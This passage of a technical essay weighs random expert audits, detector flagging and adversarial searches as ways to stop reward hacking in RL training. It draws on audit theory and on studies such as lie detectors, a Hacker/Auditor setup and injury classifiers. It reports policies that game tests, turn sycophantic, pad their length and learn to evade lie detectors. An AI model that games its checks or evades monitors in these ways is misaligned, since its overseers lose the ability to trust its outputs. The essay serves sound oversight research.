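| Honest attempts that pass | Caught error earns 0 | Caught error earns −1 | Caught error earns −9 |
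|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| None | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The harder the task, the more the policy gains from an error that the screen accepts, and the more auditing it takes to deter one. The hypothetical developer can raise the audit probability without buying more labels by auditing only outputs that pass the screen. If 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs pass, 300 random audits give each of those outputs a 10% chance of being audited instead of 3%. If a caught error earns a reward of 0, this audit rate deters errors only on tasks where honest attempts pass at least 90% of the time. If a caught error earns −9, cheating gains the policy nothing on average, even on tasks it cannot solve.

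### Flagging and random checks at equal cost

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave ask whether experts should review the responses a lie detector flags or the same number chosen at random. The number of expert labels that flagging needs is

labels = L / f + N × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

where N is the number of responses to be labelled, f is the share of them that are lies, and L is the number of lies needed to train the detector. TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates. The first term is the cost of finding lies for the detector to learn from, since experts have to read 1/f random responses for each lie they find. The second is the cost of reviewing everything the detector flags.

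Cundy and Gleave work through three cases with 120,000 responses and a detector that catches 80% of lies. In the first, half the responses are lies, and the detector trains on 3,000 lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses. In the second, only 10% of responses are lies, so finding 3,000 of them takes 30,000 labels, nearly three quarters of all the labels used. In the third, 10% of responses are still lies, but the detector trains on only 300 of them and wrongly flags 5% of truthful responses.

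| Case | Expert labels | Share of responses checked at random | Average reward for a lie, random checks | Average reward for a lie, flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half lies, 3,000 for training | 54,600 | 45.5% | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| 10% lies, 3,000 for training | 40,680 | 33.9% | 0.98 | −0.4 |
| 10% lies, 300 for training | 18,000 | 15.0% | 1.55 | −0.4 |

The rewards for random checks here are calculated from the formula in the appendix, but the paper prints −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475 instead. Each printed figure is on the same side of 1, the reward for telling the truth, as the calculated one, so the conclusion doesn't change. Random checks deter lying in the first two cases but not in the third, while flagging deters it in all three. The correction matters most in the second case, where the printed 0.24 makes random checks seem to deter lying by a comfortable margin, but their rate of 33.9% is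 barely above the break-even rate of 33.3%.

Flagging's advantage in the third case also depends on the mild penalty. If a detected lie earned −5, the same 18,000 random checks would lower the average reward for a lie to 0.95, just enough to deter lying. Flagging could also need fewer labels if experts read only some of the flagged responses. With the original rewards, reading a random 42% of them would catch a third of all lies. In the third case, that would take about 9,250 labels, including those for training the detector, compared with 40,000 for random checks alone.

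All these figures for flagging are averages over lies, and Cundy and Gleave add the condition that the policy must not learn to fool the detector. Once a policy produces mostly lies that the detector misses, as some of the GRPO policies did, the average of −0.4 no longer applies to it. Under random checks, every lie has the same expected reward, however it is phrased.

A few random checks of unflagged responses would not remove the incentive to evade the detector. Only those checks can catch lies that the detector misses, so the rate of checking would have to reach the break-even rate. In the third case, reviewers would have to read a third of the 105,000 unflagged responses, which would require 35,000 more labels. A smaller sample could still reveal evasion, but would deter it only if the penalty were much larger.

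### Auditing people who respond to the rules

Researchers have studied the same tradeoff for people who apply for benefits, loans and other scarce goods. For example, the US Supplemental Security Income programme pays only applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, and checking every report would be expensive.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, model an agency that scores applicants partly on what they report about themselves. Everyone who scores above a threshold gets a resource worth 1. The agency can audit only a limited number of applicants, and it announces its audit rule before anyone applies. A liar it catches loses the resource and pays a fine of c, but lying is otherwise free. If the agency audits a report with probability a, someone who would not have qualified honestly gains on average

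1 − (1 + c) × a

by lying. This is the break-even formula again, with U = 1, T = 0 and C = −c, so lying stops paying when a reaches 1/(1 + c).

The agency wants to minimise the largest gain that any applicant could make by lying, rather than catch as many liars as possible. Estornell and colleagues prove that the best rule is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it puts the applicant above the threshold but their true information might not. For instance, if everyone with a certain government record is sure to qualify, their reports are not suspicious, and the agency would learn nothing by auditing them. Equal probabilities are best because applicants can tell any lie without effort or expense, so if the agency audited one kind of lie less than the others, they would choose that kind.

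The result is weaker when the resource goes to the k highest scorers, because each applicant's chance of getting it then depends on what the others report. With B audits, checking the k winners at random can leave a gain from lying that exceeds the lowest achievable gain by up to 1 − (1 + c) × B/k. Random checks are still optimal if the agency wants to limit the gain from lying no matter what the other applicants report. GRPO resembles this competitive case more than the threshold case, since an output's advantage depends on the rewards of the other outputs in its group.

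In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) allow different reports to earn different payments. They judge each audit rule by its worst equilibrium, which is the pattern of reports that is worst for the agency among those where no applicant would gain by changing their report. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim to the higher payment costs the applicant 4 if the agency catches it, so the break-even probability is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%.

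When the audit rate is below 25%, everyone claims the higher payment, and when it is above 25%, everyone tells the truth. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent, and the agency's net benefit in the worst equilibrium is 0.25. Just above 25%, the net benefit rises to nearly 1.88. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than the break-even formula requires.

When reports earn different payments, they should be audited at different rates. Das and colleagues calculate the audit rate for each report by subtracting the value of the best alternative from the report's payment and dividing the result by the penalty. With a penalty of 4 and an alternative worth nothing, a false claim that pays 0.5 needs an audit rate of 12.5%, while one that pays 1 needs 25%. By the same logic, a developer who gives partial credit for passing some of the tests should audit high-scoring outputs more often.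 If all successful reports earn the same payment, the rule reduces to uniform auditing.

Heavier penalties can replace audits in this model, so doubling the penalty lets the agency halve the audit rate without changing anyone's incentives. Adjusting the audit rate in response to incoming reports gives no advantage if penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments and no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. This result is for an agency that knows in advance how common each type of applicant is, but a developer usually does not know how common a policy's different errors are.

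Applicants can also improve honestly in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. With linear costs, faking stops paying when

detection probability × stakes ≥ saving from faking

where the stakes are the difference in value between acceptance and getting caught. In one example, earning a credential costs 0.6, faking a report of assets costs 0.2 and the stakes are 2. Faking saves 0.4, so a detection probability of 20% is enough to deter it. At 5%, the applicant fakes the report, and at 40% the applicant earns the credential. Someone with two ways to fake stops only if the detection probability is high enough for both.

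Only the product of detection probability and stakes affects applicants' behaviour in this model, but the balance between the two matters to people whom an audit wrongly accuses. Once audits are frequent enough to deter cheating, further audits only accuse more honest applicants. In the simplest version of the model, the best audit level is therefore the lowest one that deters cheating. A firm that does not bear the harm to the wrongly accused prefers the largest permitted penalty and few audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the penalty, and they show that a planner who counts it therefore audits more and punishes less.

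When applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform audit rate may deter only those with the most to lose, so some cheating can remain even when the audits work as intended. A developer could similarly accept, with good reason, audits that deter errors on tasks the policy can usually solve but not on the hardest ones.

### How far the theory applies to a policy in training

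All three models assume that applicants know the audit rule before they act. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that if a firm conceals its audits, applicants respond to the audit rate they believe applies. A policy in training usually gets no description of the audit rule and learns from the rewards its sampled outputs earned.

Suppose the policy writes 20 programs with a new kind of error in one round, and experts audit a random 3% of all outputs. The experts have a 54% chance of auditing none of the 20. If that happens, the update treats the error as a success, however large the penalty would have been, and the error becomes more common. Over many rounds the penalties would arrive in the right proportion, but the policy may have changed a lot by then.

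People who learn about risks from experience have a similar difficulty. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that they choose as if they underweight events with less than a 20% chance. When researchers describe the odds to them, people often overweight rare losses. In one study that *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The same paper reports that gentle punishments with a high probability tend to deter people better than rare, severe ones. The parallel is loose because a training update does not discount a penalty that the policy has received.

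Li and colleagues prove that in GRPO without division by the standard deviation, audits affect the expected gradient from a given batch only through the product of each error's audit probability and the change in its reward. Lowering the reward by 2 for 30% of errors therefore has the same average effect as lowering it by 20 for 3% of them.

Under standard GRPO, a developer cannot make up for a very low audit rate just by choosing a larger penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the effect of a single penalty. In a group of eight outputs, the advantage of a caught error cannot fall below about −2.47, however low its reward. If the penalty is very large, each of the other seven outputs gets an advantage of about +0.35, even if some of them are errors that nobody caught. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, also limits the effect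 of a large penalty.

Even when the average update is right, rare heavy penalties make individual updates noisier. An audited error's reward differs from an unaudited one's by U − C, so the variance of the reward is a × (1 − a) × (U − C)². At the break-even point this equals

(U − T)² × (1 − a) / a

In the lie-detector example, U − T is 1, so the variance is 2 at an audit rate of one third, 6 at one seventh and 32 at 3%. This noise is a reason for the developer to prefer more audits and a moderate penalty, much as harm to honest applicants is for the planner. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a heavy penalty with a low audit rate suppressed hacking only temporarily. A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of experts' mistakes, because a correct output that an expert wrongly rejects would get −31 instead of 1.

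A reward model can average out some of this noise before it reaches the policy. If experts choose which responses to check at random, nothing in a response indicates whether it was checked. A reward model trained on enough numerical rewards would therefore learn to give every lie roughly the average reward, which is 1.55 in the third case above. The policy would then respond to roughly the expected penalty, as applicants do in the theory.

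Labels that record only which of two responses is better lose most of the information about the penalty's size. In Cundy and Gleave's simulation, undetected lies win 73% of comparisons. If a fraction a of lies is detected, then even if detected lies never won, lies would win 0.73 × (1 − a) of all comparisons, which is below half only if a exceeds about 32%. With these labels, lowering the reward for a detected lie from −1 to −5 would reduce the break-even rate from 38% to 32%. With numerical rewards, the same change reduces it from 33% to 14%. A developer who relies on heavy penalties should therefore train the reward model on numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

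The argument for auditing uniformly is also weaker for a policy, because it depends on the model being able to tell any lie without difficulty. Training can reinforce only errors that the policy sometimes makes, and the policy can favour the errors that escape review only if it can distinguish them from the rest. The DPO policies in the lie-detector experiments mostly failed to do this. Uniform auditing is therefore a cautious choice when a policy explores widely, but it probably wastes audits when the policy explores little.

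Applicants in the theory all change their behaviour at the break-even point, while a policy under a KL penalty changes more gradually. Suppose the reference model lies as often as the stored responses do, the penalty's strength β is 0.1 and the policy reaches its exact optimum. The formula for the best policy then gives these results for the random checks in the three cases:

| Case | Responses checked | Lies before training | Lies after training |
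|---|---|---|---|
| Half lies, 3,000 for training | 45.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% lies, 3,000 for training | 33.9% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 10% lies, 300 for training | 15.0% | 10% | 96% |

Random checks make lying unprofitable in the second case but hardly reduce it, because the average reward for a lie is only slightly below the reward for the truth. To bring lies down to 1%, experts would have to check about 41% of responses. The check rate therefore has to be further above break-even for a policy in training than for the applicants in Das and colleagues' example, who all become truthful as soon as the rate exceeds 25%.

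The theory also requires the agency to keep auditing after everyone has become truthful, because applicants would lie again if it announced that it had stopped. A policy that no longer produces an error gets no reward for it, so the developer could probably audit less for a time. But reinforcement learning keeps sampling new outputs, and an error that reappears may earn its full reward for several rounds before the experts see it. If the error appeared in 30 of 3,000 accepted programs, 300 random audits would find about three of them, while 30 audits would most likely find none.

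## Searching for errors the automated check would accept

Random audits reveal little about very rare errors. If experts read 300 random outputs and find nothing wrong, the highest error rate r that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)^300 = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 1%, or about 100 bad outputs among the invented developer's 10,000. After n labels without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 labels and cost $600,000.

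Adversarial sampling means searching for outputs that the screen misjudges and having experts label them. It can target mistakes the screen makes confidently, which uncertainty sampling skips. But unlike a random audit, it gives no direct evidence of how common errors are. A search might find 50 wrong programs that pass the tests whether the policy writes such programs constantly or never.

The argument for spending labels this way has four premises:

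1. Training will find errors in the screen and exploit them.
2. A search can find those errors first.
3. Labelling them repairs the screen.
4. The repair covers what training would have found.

Searches clearly do find errors. It is much less certain that they find the ones that matter in training, or that repairs last.

### Which errors training exploits

A policy can learn from an accepted error only if it sometimes makes that error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. For each kind of error they calculate

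exposure = N × p × e

where N is the number of outputs per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that contain the error, and e is the chance that the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that the error would earn a reward at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using an AI judge as its only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns that contain no real mathematics but that such judges sometimes accept. The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted examples in its fine-tuning data at different rates, which let them vary p independently of e. The table shows two runs with the same judge, each with two planted patterns.

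| Run | Pattern | Share of starting outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
| 1 | Claim to have a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | Claim to have a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| 2 | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

A prediction based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been wrong in the first run, and one based only on the pattern's frequency would have been wrong in the second.

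The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in two. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training, and the predictions based on exposure were right in nine.

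Many known weaknesses went unexploited. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common. Without planted examples, every exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything, and three runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on these problems early in training, so an accepted error had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, which lowered the advantage to 0.7 or 0.8. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread there.

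Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Four runs included a rarer planted pattern with a higher acceptance rate. In three of them, that pattern later replaced the first exploit, although its exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, an output needs a higher acceptance rate than that exploit to gain an advantage. The evidence is also limited to one small policy and patterns the researchers knew in advance.

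Other experiments also suggest that a flaw matters only if the policy can reach it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that when a policy was trained against one deliberately weakened verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The paper attributes exploitation to verifiers overrating behaviour that the policy can reach. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak judge peaked on a medical benchmark at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

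### Finding errors before training does

The most direct automated search trains a second policy to attack the screen. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use two reward models, the target R₁ and a comparison model R₂. If R₁ scores an output above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y)

with λ well above 1. Otherwise the attacker earns less than any successful attack would. It therefore learns to write outputs that the target rates highly and the comparison model rates very badly. Bukharin and colleagues keep only outputs on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.

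They attacked three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its output above an ordinary answer that human judges preferred. The attacks succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time. For comparison, they also trained a policy against each reward model in the usual way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. These policies' outputs succeeded as attacks only 18–24% of the time.

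That gap makes the search look powerful, but it also means the search mostly found errors that ordinary training had not. In an extreme case from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a fixed scrambling of the text made the attacker's responses unreadable, and at first only about 1% of them scored above reference answers from GPT-5. After reinforcement learning, all of them did. A policy that starts out writing readable answers would almost never encounter this flaw, so a developer worried about training should not use many labels on it.

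A search based on disagreement can also miss errors that training finds. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker may overlook a bad output if every reward model rates it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a second reward model. They start with a policy trained to prefer bad responses and use it to build each response one token at a time. At each step, they choose the likely next token that best combines a high reward with fluent text. This should produce a bad response with a high score, but the response is not guaranteed to be bad.

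Expert labels are useful for checking whether an apparent error is real. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an attacker writes program changes that pass a task's tests but behave differently from a reference solution. When the attacker had not seen the reference, 28 of its 91 apparent exploits reproduced it. A developer who treated all 91 as errors would have trained the automated check to reject correct programs.

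### From human attackers to retrained reward models

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed searching for disagreements between a reward model and its human labellers, but they did not build a system to do this. Other researchers later had people write text to fool a classifier, such as a detector of offensive language, and then retrained the classifier on those examples.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to a setting where a single failure could count as a catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier missed, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested word substitutions. Ziegler and colleagues also generated paraphrases and replaced about 19,000 of the classifier's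 ordinary training examples with the results.

The final classifier took about twice as long to fool as the original, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. But it did not measurably improve on random continuations. The two classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 examples, which is too few misses to show whether one was somewhat better.

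Later that year, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* wrote for the team that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher still found a graphic death that the classifier rated as safe. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learnt to recognise the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and the classifier had been too small to learn much from them. The team recommended rewarding attackers for finding the worst failures and retraining after every small batch, so that old tricks would stop working.

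Automated attackers make frequent retraining easier. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary answer preferred over an attack. After two rounds of searching and retraining, their attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. In a test with a simulated true reward, though, the best performance reached during training rose only slightly. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. The procedure also took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

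Pathmanathan and Huang generated bad variants for only 5% of their training pairs. Retraining the reward model on the variants that fooled it made it more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspelling and changes of capitalisation, without reducing its ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence that a modest number of examples can make a reward model more robust to known kinds of change, but a policy in training may find other kinds.

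### A hacker and an auditor

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator and a reward model against each other, so the search for errors continues throughout training. The generator receives +1 for a wrong reasoning step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects and −1 for a correct step. The reward model is rewarded for classifying steps correctly. An automatic comparison with a reference solution supplies the true labels.

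Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to write outputs that a fixed reward model scores highly.
2. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an output is genuine. Its genuine examples are human-preferred answers that also pass a check specific to the task. Its examples of exploits are Hacker outputs that outscore those answers, with priority for those that differ from them most in the reward model's internal activity.
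3. The Hacker's reward includes a term proportional to log A, so it also learns to evade the Auditor. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is fooling it.
4. The developer fixes the Auditor and trains a new policy on an adjusted reward.

The adjusted reward is

R(x, y) × A^γ

where a larger γ punishes suspected exploits more heavily. With γ = 2, an output with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. (These are the Auditor's average estimates for genuine outputs and exploits in one test.) The formula needs positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward would make the output look better.

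Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit: giving up correct answers when a user disagrees (sycophancy), writing at needless length, and gaming programming tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Bukharin and colleagues' method | Reward model retrained on Hacker outputs | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
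| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Test gaming, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Passing held-out tests, % | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor also gave the best overall results with two other models. But nearly a fifth of the programs still gamed the tests, compared with 4% before reinforcement learning.

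The last two columns use the same search, which helped more when used for the Auditor than for retraining. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks outputs throughout training. But the Auditor is also a one-time fix, since it does not change during that training. Its advantage more likely comes from reading the reward model's internal activity. In one test set of high-scoring outputs, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine outputs and 0.89 for exploits, which makes them nearly impossible to separate by score.

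A fixed detector may also fail later, as the lie detectors did when policies learnt to evade them. Beigi and colleagues expect the game with the Hacker to prevent this, but they give little evidence about longer or stronger training. They also report that the Auditor misclassified 4–9% of high-scoring outputs, which implies an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.85, but they report areas of 0.79 to 0.84. The figures probably come from different test sets.

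The method uses no expert labels for exploits. In one variant, the task's own measures confirmed each exploit before the Auditor learnt from it, and the results were slightly worse. Expert labels may therefore add little for exploits this blatant. They would probably matter more for errors that no simple measure can confirm.

### Whether repairs last

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* provides the clearest test of whether repairs last. The researchers identified 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage in a training run on counselling conversations. They then built about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a reply that had none of these habits with one that had at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before on ordinary test pairs (78.6%, compared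 with 78.5%). A policy trained with it hacked it again, mostly through different habits.

This test should have favoured repair, because the examples came from training and so covered errors that a policy had found. But the preferred reply in each new pair had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could have passed on some of that model's other mistakes, which may have weakened the repair. Expert labels would have avoided this problem.

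Blocking individual exploits also helped only briefly in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. In two runs they used a rule to reject the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In two other runs they rejected the pattern the judge accepted most often, but this did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 agent tasks that found varied exploits within the same tasks, so blocking one exploit can leave others available.

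Repairs sometimes carry over to related errors. An Auditor that had learnt only from sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced test gaming only from 61% to 48%. This result and the longer training that Bukharin and colleagues achieved suggest that a repair usually delays exploitation and covers similar errors, but that further searches are still needed.

### When a search deserves part of the budget

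A search has the clearest advantage when errors are rare and severe. If one output in 1,000 is bad, random review at $20 a label costs about $20,000 per error found. If one in five of a search's candidates were a real error, each confirmed error would cost about $100 in labels, plus the cost of computing. When errors are common, random review finds them without a search and also shows how common they are.

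Some searches need almost no expert time. Lyu and colleagues did not need an expert to tell that their 14 patterns were wrong, and testing each on 471 problems took about 6,600 calls to the judge. At the hypothetical developer's price of 1 cent a check, those calls would cost $66, about as much as three expert labels. After a search finds a flaw, the developer can often write a simple detector for it and count how many of the current 10,000 outputs contain it. Multiplying that count by the judge's acceptance rate gives the exposure, and the flaws with the highest exposure should come first.

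Low exposure is less reassuring when one failure would do serious harm. If a single program in a round deletes a user's files, labeling 300 random programs has a 97% chance of missing it, and the harm is serious even if such programs stay rare. A search can target them directly, but an unsuccessful search shows only that such programs, if any exist, are hard to find with that method and effort.

The developer loses little by moving some labels from random review to a search. If it used 50 of its 300 labels to check the search's candidates, it would have 250 left for random review. If those 250 revealed no errors, the highest plausible error rate would be 1.2%, compared with 1.0% if all 300 had gone to random review and revealed none.
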